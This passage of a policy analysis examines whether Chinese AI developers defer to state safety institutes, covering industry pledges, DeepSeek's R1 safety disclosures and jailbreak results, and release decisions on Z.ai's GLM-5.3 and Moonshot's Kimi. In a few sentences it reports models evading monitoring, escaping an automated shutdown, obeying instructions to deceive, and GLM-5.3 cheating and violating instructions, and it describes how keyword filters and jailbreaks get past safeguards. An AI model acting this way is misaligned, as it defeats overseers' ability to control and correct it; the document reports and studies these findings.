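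AIIA's pledge had 17 original signatories: the seven leading developers in the table below, plus 01.AI, 360, Ant Group, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI company, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime. Some are hard to recognise in the English list because it translates their legal names literally. DeepSeek, for example, appears as "DeepQuest" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything". By July 2025, Honor, Qi An-Xin, Sangfor, Vivo and ZTE had also signed, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) on that year's World AI Conference. These five make phones, network equipment or security products, so the pledge had spread across the industry, but no other leading model developer had joined.

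| Developer | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | No | Yes |
| Baidu | No | Yes |
| ByteDance | No | Yes, through its cloud company Volcano Engine |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes |
| MiniMax | Joined later | Yes |
| Moonshot | No | No |
| StepFun | No | No |
| Tencent | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes |

Companies may have reasons to sign the AIIA pledge beyond CAICT's persuasion. Singer points out that MIIT's backing gives the pledge weight, and that AIIA's earlier work has turned into law. In 2019 and 2020, working groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and an industry pledge, which became a foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that remembered this might sign to prepare for regulation or influence it.

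The absence of Moonshot and StepFun is harder to explain. Both are young, but so are MiniMax and 01.AI, which signed. Indifference to frontier risk doesn't seem to explain StepFun's absence, since one of its founders signed a much stronger statement in 2025. Neither company has publicly explained its absence, and CAICT has not said whether it invited them. An administrative reason, such as not belonging to AIIA when it collected signatures, is as plausible as a principled one.

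### The 2025 reissue and DeepSeek's absence

In July 2025 CnAISDA published a revised pledge at the World AI Conference. CAICT led the work, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, presented the pledge alongside representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and other institutes. The first five promises stayed the same. In the sixth, the drafters removed the references to agents and robots and added a promise to prevent misuse of AI "in high-risk scenarios", which they did not define. A new seventh promise covers international cooperation, including sharing experience in assessing risks.

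Concordia AI reported that, at the same session, Yu warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. His institute, CAICT, evidently had these high-risk scenarios in mind, but the text did not ask companies to make any promises that named them.

AI Frontiers described DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from this second round. There are several possible explanations, and a refusal to renew its promises is one of the weaker ones. A refusal, six months after the R1 model made DeepSeek famous, would be an important sign that the institutes could ask little of it.

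DeepSeek does not appear to have dropped out altogether, since AIIA's pledge started with 17 signatories and gained five, and CAICT still counted 22 in January 2026. DeepSeek may instead have disliked the new text, but the additions were vague and would have required little of it. The promise to take part in international dialogues might have put DeepSeek off, since it has stayed out of the Seoul commitments, but there is no direct evidence for that.

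The simplest explanation for DeepSeek's absence is that there was no second round of signing for companies to join. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) describes itself as an initiative of the network's members, all of them institutes or universities, and lists no company signatories. CAICT said it would put the framework into practice through disclosure and testing, working with the companies that had signed the 2024 pledge. Its January 2026 report gives the number of signatures for that pledge, but says of the 2025 framework only that CAICT led its publication. Unless AI Frontiers was relying on an unpublished list, Alibaba and Tencent were absent too.

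AIIA returned to one of the deleted subjects in early February 2026, when 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents. The newsletter AI Safety in China does not name the companies, so it is unclear whether the leading developers took part. It cites the commitments as evidence that AIIA was working on agents before the rise of OpenClaw. At least on timing, the alliance was not simply following the government's warnings. Fewer companies signed than the 22 that signed the general pledge, possibly because AIIA approached only those that build or host agents.

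### What signatories did afterwards

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they set a deadline, the Paris summit, for a framework of thresholds and responses. The Chinese signatories were Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI. None of them had fulfilled the commitments by October 2025, eight months after the summit, according to AI Frontiers.

Foreign companies also complied unevenly, but most of the well-known ones had at least published something. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had frameworks by November 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a table by the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, rates how far companies had carried out their commitments, from "substantially implemented" to unclear.

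Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the GLM-5.3 weights in August 2026 resembles part of the Seoul procedure, but Z.ai announced the delay for one model and had not published a rule in advance. Outsiders therefore can't tell what result would have made Z.ai wait longer, or whether it would treat the next model the same way.

AIIA's signatories have a better record, partly because they had promised less. CAICT began collecting examples of how they were keeping the pledge in March 2025, and 18 companies, apparently including DeepSeek, disclosed their practices that July. A public website now summarises 43 common practices. Concordia AI found the disclosures relatively generic, with little detail about individual companies. Most signatories answered CAICT's request for information, which is some evidence of cooperation. But they could have described what they were already doing, so the disclosures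 don't show that any company started a practice because of the pledge.

In a passage on deciding which risks are acceptable, CAICT's governance report separates red lines from frontier risks. Its example for red lines is Alibaba, which has defined compliance points for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For frontier risks, the example is OpenAI, whose framework sorts models by how much they could contribute to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Elsewhere in the report, the examples of work on dangerous capability thresholds are also foreign. CAICT would probably have cited a Chinese company for frontier risks if it had known of a suitable one, because the report is meant to guide Chinese industry and thanks Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu for their help.

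"Red line" can be as ambiguous as *anquan*. In the Seoul debate, it means a level of danger at which a developer must stop. CAICT uses it in this passage to mean legal and regulatory requirements, so a Chinese company could truthfully say that it observes red lines without having considered whether its model could escape human control.

### Has any company adopted the Shanghai framework?

The July 2025 framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI sets thresholds, which AIIA's pledge does not. The two organisations wrote it as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. No company co-signed it, and there is no public record of a developer adopting it as company policy.

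Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI had a practical reason to adapt the framework that a Chinese state laboratory had just published, because they were already late with the ones they had promised at Seoul. If they gave much weight to the lab's authority, this was an easy opportunity to defer to it. Three months later, AI Frontiers found that they had still not met their commitments. Three months is a short time to write a corporate policy, and a company could be using parts of the framework privately. But a company that adopted it would have had good reason to say so, because doing so would have answered the criticism that it had broken its promise.

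Companies do work on documents with the institutes. Besides the three that helped CAICT with its governance report, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Lenovo and China Telecom had employees who contributed to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI helped lead that project for the World Internet Conference, and staff from CAICT, BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab also took part. Lending an expert to such a project takes a few days of work, whereas adopting the Shanghai framework could prevent a company from launching a product.

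The state institutes have not given companies a single standard, so a company that wanted to follow them would first have to choose between them. CAICT promotes its own pledge and its own governance framework, which is built around management, technology and industry cooperation. Shanghai AI Lab has a different framework with different tests. Both institutes belong to CnAISDA, but the pledge CnAISDA issued in July 2025 does not include the lab's thresholds, even though the pledge and the lab's framework came out at the same conference.

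### Who attends the dialogues

Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, is the most senior company figure known to have signed the Shanghai Consensus, a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting held in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025. The statement warned that some AI systems already showed an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' control. It called for safety assurances from frontier developers, global red lines on AI behaviour that outsiders could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Other signatories included scientists from Shanghai AI Lab, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, and the Canadian researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

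By signing, Zhu endorsed a demand for red lines that his company's larger competitors had not accepted in the AIIA pledge. This does not bind StepFun, which has not announced any red lines of its own. His signature is evidence that one founder takes the danger seriously. It is not clear evidence of influence by a state institute, because he signed alongside both foreign and Chinese scientists.

Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, went further in October 2025 and signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compares eight developers, and Zhang was the only one of their leaders to sign. Some employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, but nobody from DeepSeek or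 Alibaba Cloud did. No Chinese state institute organised the statement. Zhang may have signed such a strong statement out of his own convictions, which could also explain Z.ai's caution about GLM-5.3.

Company leaders were much less visible at the institutes' own events. CnAISDA's session at the 2025 conference was the first plenary there devoted to AI safety. The best-known speakers were officials, professors and the heads of institutes such as CAICT. Concordia AI says people from industry also took part, but names no executive of a leading Chinese developer among the notable participants.

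"Enterprises" took part in CnAISDA's closed meeting at the 2026 conference, but the Institute for AI International Governance does not name them or say how senior their representatives were. The four speakers it names came from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab. The headline speakers at Concordia AI's safety forum that month also came from universities, state institutes and international bodies, and none were company executives.

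In the reports by Graylin and colleagues, Triolo saw major developers and the institutes appear together at the conference in technical workshops, policy discussions and international dialogues. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news outlet, found safety prominent in the high-level forums, but companies appeared more concerned with making AI cheaper to run. Graylin similarly heard in private that loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities but was gaining attention in some of the safety institutes.

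Attendance lists will probably never show whether Chinese AI companies defer to state institutes. Concordia AI and several universities held a workshop on AI emergencies alongside the 2025 conference, and industry representatives attended. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who was there. An engineer can then admit a problem that the company would deny in public, so the meetings most likely to change a company's position may also leave the least evidence.

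### What a refusal can show

Promises as loose as AIIA's are easy to make, so a signature is weak evidence of what a company will do. A refusal is still informative, because a company must have some reason to turn down a promise that commits it to so little. But a missing signature counts as a refusal only if someone asked the company to sign.

According to Singer, the organisers of the Seoul summit approached Chinese companies beforehand, and only Z.ai signed at the time. He cautions that the others were not necessarily uninterested. It is also unknown which companies the organisers approached, and they may have overlooked DeepSeek, which was still obscure in early 2024. There is no evidence that Moonshot or StepFun was invited to sign the AIIA pledge, and there was probably nothing for DeepSeek to sign in the 2025 reissue.

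Even a definite refusal to sign a pledge would be a poor predictor of a company's conduct. Moonshot signed neither of the general pledges, yet in October 2026 Concordia AI ran the headline "Kimi curbs cyber offense", about Moonshot's Kimi models.

Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent signed the Chinese pledge, which promises safety teams and tests, but did not sign the Seoul one. They may have wanted to avoid the Seoul pledge's thresholds, or to avoid joining a list kept by foreign governments. Singer notes that ideas about governance gain legitimacy in China when people can trace them to Chinese roots, which favours the second explanation. But three Chinese companies did sign the Seoul pledge, so there was no general ban on doing so.

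If the five companies signed a Chinese pledge with thresholds, they probably objected to Seoul because of its foreign sponsors, and if they refused, the thresholds were probably the reason. CnAISDA could have offered them such a pledge in July 2025, when Shanghai AI Lab had the thresholds ready, but it reissued the softer text. As far as the public record shows, no Chinese institute has asked the leading developers to promise to stop at set thresholds.

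## What companies' technical reports cite and disclose

When developers release a model, they usually publish a technical report on how they trained it and how it scored on standard tests. A company that had adopted a state institute's risk benchmark could easily report its results there. But China's leading developers publish safety results for very few of their models. DeepSeek eventually published detailed safety results for R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, but it used foreign benchmarks and its own questions. Its safety report cites no test by CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI or Beijing-AISI.

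### How often developers publish safety results

SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that the nine leading developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review relays the main figures from a Reuters account, and subtraction gives the other two (22 and 13):

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for the specific model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
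| A safety result for the specific model, but only later | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result it could match to the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

SemiAnalysis could count only what was public. Companies may have tested many of the 813 models privately, and probably tested those behind public chatbots, because Chinese rules require providers to evaluate such services. The count therefore measures openness and is a poor guide to how much companies test.

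The nine companies average 95 releases each, so the total probably includes many small or minor versions. A company that published thorough tests of its flagship and nothing on ten smaller versions would have a disclosure rate of 9%. The period also starts before ChatGPT and before China's 2023 regulation on generative AI, and the overall figures don't show whether companies have become more open since then.

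SemiAnalysis still had good reason to look for results on each model, because a successor can differ in important ways. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 about three months after GLM-5.3. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that GLM-5.4 was the company's first model to pass its working data through the same group of layers several times. Because of this design change, a safety result for GLM-5.3 may not hold for GLM-5.4.

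Unless SemiAnalysis missed some disclosures, at most 31 of the 857 releases came with a published score on a state institute's safety benchmark, and the true number could be zero. The summary figures don't identify the benchmarks or separate frontier risks from offensive or politically sensitive answers. They also combine companies with different disclosure practices. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers.

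### What DeepSeek disclosed when it released R1

DeepSeek's documents on R1 show in more detail what one company chooses to disclose. They mostly cover a single model from 2025, so the discussion below describes those documents, not the industry as a whole.

The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores the company on a long list of indicators, with one point for each kind of information it disclosed. DeepSeek earned the point for capabilities because it tested R1 on 18 benchmarks and competitions, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and published the results at release. It did not earn the equivalent point for risks because it published no risk evaluation at the time.

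In the original R1 paper, DeepSeek described a stage of training that rewarded the model for being helpful and harmless. To judge harmlessness, DeepSeek checked R1's written reasoning as well as its final answers. It did not report how well this training had worked.

DeepSeek did earn a point for listing the risks it considers. The main list, in a public statement about its models and algorithms, has seven items:

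- hallucination
- privacy
- copyright
- data security
- content safety
- bias
- discrimination

CRFM gives developers a hypothetical example of a full answer for each indicator. Its example list of risks includes cybersecurity and the design of biological weapons. DeepSeek's list includes neither, although "content safety" might cover requests for help with them.

DeepSeek's rules for users are closer to content compliance. One version of its user agreement prohibits prompting the model for content that opposes the basic principles of China's constitution, subverts state power or undermines national unity. The terms of use on its English-language site instead prohibit hateful content, pornography, the promotion of terrorism and instructions for crimes, among other things. Companies everywhere write terms to suit local law, but the difference shows that DeepSeek's most specific statements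 about harmful content follow legal requirements. DeepSeek could have written them without any involvement from CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab.

CRFM also looked for information on organisations that had evaluated R1 before its release and on parties that DeepSeek had contracted to evaluate its risks, but found none. A company can earn both points by stating that there were no such organisations or parties, which DeepSeek did not do. CRFM's hypothetical example answer about contractors includes the entry "0 government entities". A state institute may therefore have tested R1 before its release, but the public documents don't show whether one did.

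### The safety report that followed peer review

DeepSeek disclosed much more in September 2025, eight months after R1's release, when *Nature* published a paper on the model. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The company added details about the model's training data and safety in response to reviewers' comments. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said that without this kind of openness it is very hard to evaluate whether such systems pose risks.

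The peer review of DeepSeek's R1 paper at *Nature* is clearer evidence of outsiders changing what the company disclosed than anything known about its dealings with a state institute. The reviewers had leverage because a journal can reject a paper, and DeepSeek presumably wanted the prestige of publishing in *Nature*. CAICT has less to offer a company that is already famous. But the reviewers changed only what DeepSeek wrote about R1 and had no effect on its release, since anyone could already download the model.

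The tests in the safety report, which is part of the paper's supplement, begin with six public benchmarks, all made mainly by researchers outside China. DeepSeek took most of the scores for four of them from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, as it stood in April 2025. It ran Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench itself. Higher scores are safer, and R1's scores here cover its reasoning as well as its answers:

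| Benchmark | Made by | What it mainly tests | R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | Researchers in the US and Europe | Self-harm, child abuse, scams, illegal items | 97.5% | 100% |
| BBQ | New York University researchers | Social bias | 96.6% | 92.1% |
| Anthropic Red Team | Anthropic | Hate speech, violence, dishonest behaviour | 96.2% | 99.7% |
| XSTest | Researchers in Europe and the US | Unsafe answers and needless refusals | 95.3% | 96.4% |
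| Do-Not-Answer | Researchers in the UAE and Australia | Requests that a model should refuse | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| HarmBench | Center for AI Safety and US universities | Many kinds of misuse, including copyright | 89.3% | 83.3% |

HarmBench is the closest of the six to a frontier-risk test, because it includes questions on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. R1's 89.3% also depends on a filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service, which people who download the weights don't get. Without the filter, R1 scored 35%, or 58% when the testers ignored its reasoning and judged its final answers.

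DeepSeek attributes R1's poor result on HarmBench to copyright, since the model supplied song lyrics when the benchmark expected it to refuse. This may well be right, but the company published only an overall score, so readers can't tell how many of the failures involved song lyrics rather than more dangerous requests, such as help with a chemical weapon.

### DeepSeek's own questions and filter

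DeepSeek also wrote its own safety test, covering 28 subjects. For each subject, it wrote 20 questions in Chinese and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. The subjects include gambling, cults, threats to national security, religious discrimination and marriage ethics. One subject is cybercrime, but none is devoted to biological or chemical weapons, or to models deceiving their developers or escaping human control.

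The company then combined the questions with a collection of 2,232 jailbreak instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer was unsafe, and DeepSeek found that it agreed with human reviewers on more than 95% of a sample. These are the shares of unsafe answers:

| Model | Ordinary questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1, without the filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1, with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
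| DeepSeek-V3, without the filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |

DeepSeek says the results for other companies' models include any outside filters, so R1 with the filter is the fairest comparison for its online service. For someone running a downloaded copy, the relevant figure is 85.9%. This is in line with what CAISI found that same month when it tried a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek had reached a similar conclusion about R1 on its own and published it in one of the world's best-known journals.

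DeepSeek's remedy was to advise anyone building a service on R1 to add a similar filter. This is reasonable advice for a business protecting its customers, but it does not stop a user who wants the harmful answers. By then DeepSeek could not recall the weights, but it could still have held back later models until they resisted jailbreaks better. The safety report sets no such condition.

The filter first compares each user's question with a list of sensitive keywords. If there is a match, DeepSeek-V3 reads the conversation, checks the answer against 11 rules, and decides whether the service should withdraw it. A dangerous request that avoids the keywords would therefore never reach this review.

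The rules for DeepSeek's filter cover both content compliance and dangerous misuse. One requires answers to follow local laws and policies. Another bars the model from causing panic by predicting an earthquake or a stock market crash within the next six months. A third prohibits help with hacking, weapons and controlled biochemicals. The third rule addresses a frontier risk, but DeepSeek doesn't report how well the filter enforces that rule by itself.

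With jailbreaks, the filter kept the rate of unsafe answers low mainly by refusing 87.3% of the time. A high refusal rate also helped in the safety report's tests of the models in 50 languages, where DeepSeek gave five points for a safe and informative answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. On this scale, R1 scored 85.9% with the filter and 74.2% without it, compared with 88.3% for Claude. The scoring makes sense for a chatbot, but it can make a service that mostly declines to answer look nearly as safe as its rivals.

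All of these tests measure what R1 writes in a conversation. By October 2026, concerns about DeepSeek had shifted to how its models behave as agents. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI-safety group found stronger safety controls in the company's latest model than in earlier versions. On long tasks, however, the model could still obey instructions to deceive, exploit blind spots in monitoring, and turn off a program meant to stop it, and a perfect score on DeepSeek's 1,120 questions would not rule out any of this.

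### Citing a capability benchmark and citing a danger

DeepSeek uses Chinese benchmarks to test its models' abilities. R1 scored 91.8% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 86.5% on C-Eval, a set of exam-style questions in Chinese written mainly by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua University. The difference indicates that R1 knows more, or reasons better about what it knows, but C-Eval doesn't test whether a model is dangerous.

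DeepSeek's safety report on R1 cites no frontier-risk finding from a state institute. Shanghai AI Lab found in February 2026 that DeepSeek-V3-0324 escaped an automated shutdown process in half of its runs. In a later report, DeepSeek could cite this result, repeat the experiment on a new model and give the new rate. This would count as adoption, and it would become deference if DeepSeek then postponed the new model because the lab considered the rate too high.

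The R1 report came too early for that experiment, but DeepSeek had at least three other Chinese tests available and used none of them in the report. Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench, which covers biological, chemical and cyber weapons, was available in 2024, as was the first version of CAICT's benchmark, which includes questions about models seeking power. Another Chinese group, SuperCLUE, had published a safety benchmark in September 2023, according to ChinAI.

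### Joint authorship

Author lists may also show influence. Companies and institutes sometimes work together, as CAICT and Ant Group did on the test of R1's reasoning, but Beijing-AISI's ForesightSafety Bench and Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 report credit no developer.

Joint authorship is mainly evidence of collaboration, since either side may be influencing the other. Joint authorship would be better evidence of influence if the company later used the joint method to make decisions about its own models.

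DeepSeek evidently thought of checking R1's reasoning for harmful content before CAICT did. Its original paper on R1 describes doing so during training, and CAICT and Ant could look for sensitive material in the model's reasoning only once the model existed. After their tests, DeepSeek published separate HarmBench scores with and without the reasoning, which an outsider could easily mistake for a sign of CAICT's influence.

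### Why companies may not cite the institutes

Indifference to frontier risk is one possible reason. It fits the finding by Graylin and colleagues that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, and DeepSeek's lists of risks read as if lawyers had a large part in writing them. But a company that cared only about compliance would have little reason to publish the 85.9% figure in an international journal. DeepSeek appears to have taken misuse seriously, at least once reviewers asked about it, while saying much less publicly about loss of control.

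Companies may also be keeping their test results secret. A company may not want to advertise that its model is good at hacking, give regulators a reason to intervene, or help attackers by publishing detailed results. DeepSeek could have run frontier tests internally without publishing them, and neither CRFM nor SemiAnalysis would have found them. CAICT leaves names out of most of its results, as ChinAI points out, so a company that cited its own bad score would reveal something CAICT had kept confidential.

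A company may also prefer benchmarks that foreign readers know. The evidence for this is good in the case of R1. DeepSeek used HELM, which let it compare its model with Claude and GPT-4o on tests that American researchers already trusted, and its reviewers included an engineer at a Western company. Moonshot also compares itself with American rivals. Willison reported that the benchmarks Moonshot published when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A CAICT score does little to help a customer choose between these models if CAICT has tested only the Chinese one.

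The institutes had also published few recent results on frontier risk that companies could cite at the time. CAICT's May 2025 benchmark update reported only on hallucination, according to ChinAI. Its results for coding models came out in July, probably too late for a paper that appeared in September.

Several people told Graylin and colleagues that American restrictions on computing power undermine safety by leaving Chinese labs with fewer resources for testing. This could explain why a lab skips long and expensive tests of agents, but not the choice of benchmarks for R1, because asking a model a few hundred questions from SALAD-Bench takes about as much computing power as asking it a few hundred from HarmBench. People in the Chinese industry also have an interest in making this argument, since they want the restrictions lifted.

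A preference for internationally known tests can explain why DeepSeek chose HarmBench over SALAD-Bench for its report on R1. It can't explain why the company published no results on deception, self-replication or loss of control, because foreign researchers had tests for those too. Indifference or secrecy is a more likely reason for those omissions, but outsiders can't tell which without knowing whether DeepSeek ran such tests and withheld the results.

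## Company decisions about releasing risky models

No Chinese developer is publicly known to have delayed, altered or cancelled a release because of a state institute's finding. Two developers did limit models in 2026 because the models were good at hacking. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August, and in October Moonshot announced that it had deliberately weakened the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to the published accounts, which mention no state institute, both companies based their decisions on their own measurements.

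Release decisions test a company's deference to state institutes more than pledges or citations do, because a company that holds back a model can lose customers, publicity and its lead over rivals. Z.ai, however, lost less by its delay than it might seem.

### What Z.ai saw in GLM-5.3

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. All the improvement came from post-training, in which the developer gives an existing model tasks and rewards good results. Some of the tasks involved finding security flaws. On the model's public page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

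The surprise mainly concerned exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to attack a system. Z.ai had wanted a model that was good at finding flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and got one that was also much better at exploiting them. Z.ai published these scores:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
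| ExploitGym | Tasks completed within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 70 | 293 |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards exploiting real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 76.5% |

GLM-5.3 was slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but completed fewer than half as many ExploitGym tasks. Other companies' closed models could therefore already do what Z.ai was warning about. The new danger was that anyone would soon be able to download and modify such a model, and Z.ai admitted it could not control that.

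### What the delay covered

Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and promised to release the weights within two weeks, after some hardening. 杨 (2026) reports in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* that the aim was to limit the model's usefulness for attacks as far as possible while keeping its value to defenders. Axios reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments in the meantime. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a Wired article that ChinaTechNews republished, also describes a limited release to trusted partners.

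But Z.ai gave the model to every subscriber to its coding plan on the day of the announcement, 杨 reports, and subscriptions started at $18 a month. Five days later it opened the API, which lets other companies' software use the model, according to 凤凰网科技's *智谱GLM-5.3上线* (2026). The security partners may have had a version with fewer restrictions, but the published accounts do not explain how their access differed.

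Z.ai therefore delayed only the weights, which may even have helped its business. Until Z.ai released them, nobody else could run a copy, so customers had to use Z.ai or a platform it supplied.

Moonshot has left similar gaps between launching a model and publishing its weights. It released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). For K3.1 Pro, the planned gap was 11 or 12 days. Z.ai's two-week delay was only slightly longer, although Z.ai said it had added the delay specifically for safety.

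The British and American institutes tested K3's hacking skills before the planned release of its weights. They found that in ExploitBench's 41 tasks it never reached the most severe outcome, which is running code of its choice on the target. A Chinese institute could have done the same during the two-week wait for GLM-5.3's weights, since it needed only a subscription to begin testing, but no such assessment is public.

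Z.ai also did not apply the delay to the whole GLM-5.3 family. It published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, while the main model's weights were still on hold. Z.ai may have judged Flash less dangerous, but no published rule explains why the main model had to wait and Flash did not.

### Who worked with Z.ai

The names of the early-access partners are not public, but Z.ai has identified some of the teams that used its models to look for flaws in real software. More than ten had done so since GLM-5.2, including Tsinghua University, the security firm Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026). *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) adds Nankai University and the security firms Venustech, DarkNavy, CyberKunlun and Cloudbreak. Some of these teams may also have had early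 access, but neither article confirms it.

CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI and Beijing-AISI are missing from these lists. Tsinghua is a founding member of CnAISDA, so that network of safety institutes had an indirect connection to the work. But the teams were using the models to search other people's code, and finding a bug in Android with Z.ai's model is very different from advising Z.ai on whether to publish the model. The teams found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity.

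State bodies were more clearly involved after the search. Z.ai submitted the flaws to CNNVD and CNVD, China's national vulnerability databases, so that developers could fix them. There is no sign that the state bodies running these databases had a say in the release.

Z.ai publicised the names of security firms but did not announce approval from any state institute, which would have been at least as useful in its marketing. This is modest evidence that the institutes had no major part in the decision, though Z.ai could have consulted one privately.

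The official press did not treat GLM-5.3 as a threat either. Beijing Daily's *北京自研大模型网络安全能力实现重大突破* (2026) celebrated the model as a breakthrough for the city and did not mention the delay. A Z.ai representative told the newspaper that China needed "controllable" frontier models, meaning domestic ones, to defend its digital infrastructure.

### What happened when the weights came out

Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, exactly two weeks after the announcement, keeping to a date it had chosen before the safety evaluation was complete. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), Z.ai said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber abilities. Neither that report nor the model's public page gives the evaluation's results, describes what the hardening changed, or specifies what result would have stopped the release.

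The licence's only safety condition requires an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion to undergo a security review before it offers GLM-5.3 as a service. This could be useful, because a large cloud company might give millions of users access to the model. But it would not affect a criminal gang that downloads the weights, and it also burdens the companies best placed to undercut Z.ai's own service. The model's page has since recorded more than 410,000 downloads in a single month.

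Outside tests suggest that the hardening achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that researchers at Anthropic got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open weights look dangerous, but the US government's CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular recorded successful multistage attacks and, in a separate evaluation, cases in which the model violated its instructions.

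AI Safety in China reported that CAICT's 2025 tests, which included Z.ai's coding models, had already found weak safeguards against misuse for hacking. If Z.ai had responded by requiring stronger safeguards for future releases, resistance to simple jailbreaks would have been an obvious thing to improve before it published GLM-5.3.

### Moonshot's limits on Kimi

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and from the environments where the model practised tasks. It kept the data for general coding. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

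The reduction is better evidence of restraint than a two-week wait, because Moonshot permanently gave up some of the model's ability. It could also have advertised the higher score, as Z.ai did with its own. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls the company's account of the reduction frank and unusual for a model launch.

Moonshot's sacrifice was still limited. K3.1 Pro remained better at hacking than K3, and it could still compete on ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot presented the model as a rival to the top American models on coding. Most customers would probably not notice the missing hacking skills.

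Moonshot also stated a principle, which Z.ai had not done. It aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is close to a self-imposed threshold, but each time another developer releases a better hacking model, Moonshot can publish a more dangerous one without breaking its rule. If "absolute" includes closed models, the rule already allows Moonshot to publish a much stronger hacking model than Kimi K3, since the best closed models were well ahead of K3 on the exploit tests that Z.ai published.

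The red and yellow lines in Shanghai AI Lab's framework would stay the same if a competitor released a model. Moonshot could have announced that K3.1 Pro was in the lab's green or yellow zone for cyberattacks, but the published accounts of its decision do not mention the zones. Moonshot also never signed AIIA's pledge, so CAICT probably did not persuade it to make the cuts.

### Decisions inside DeepSeek and ByteDance

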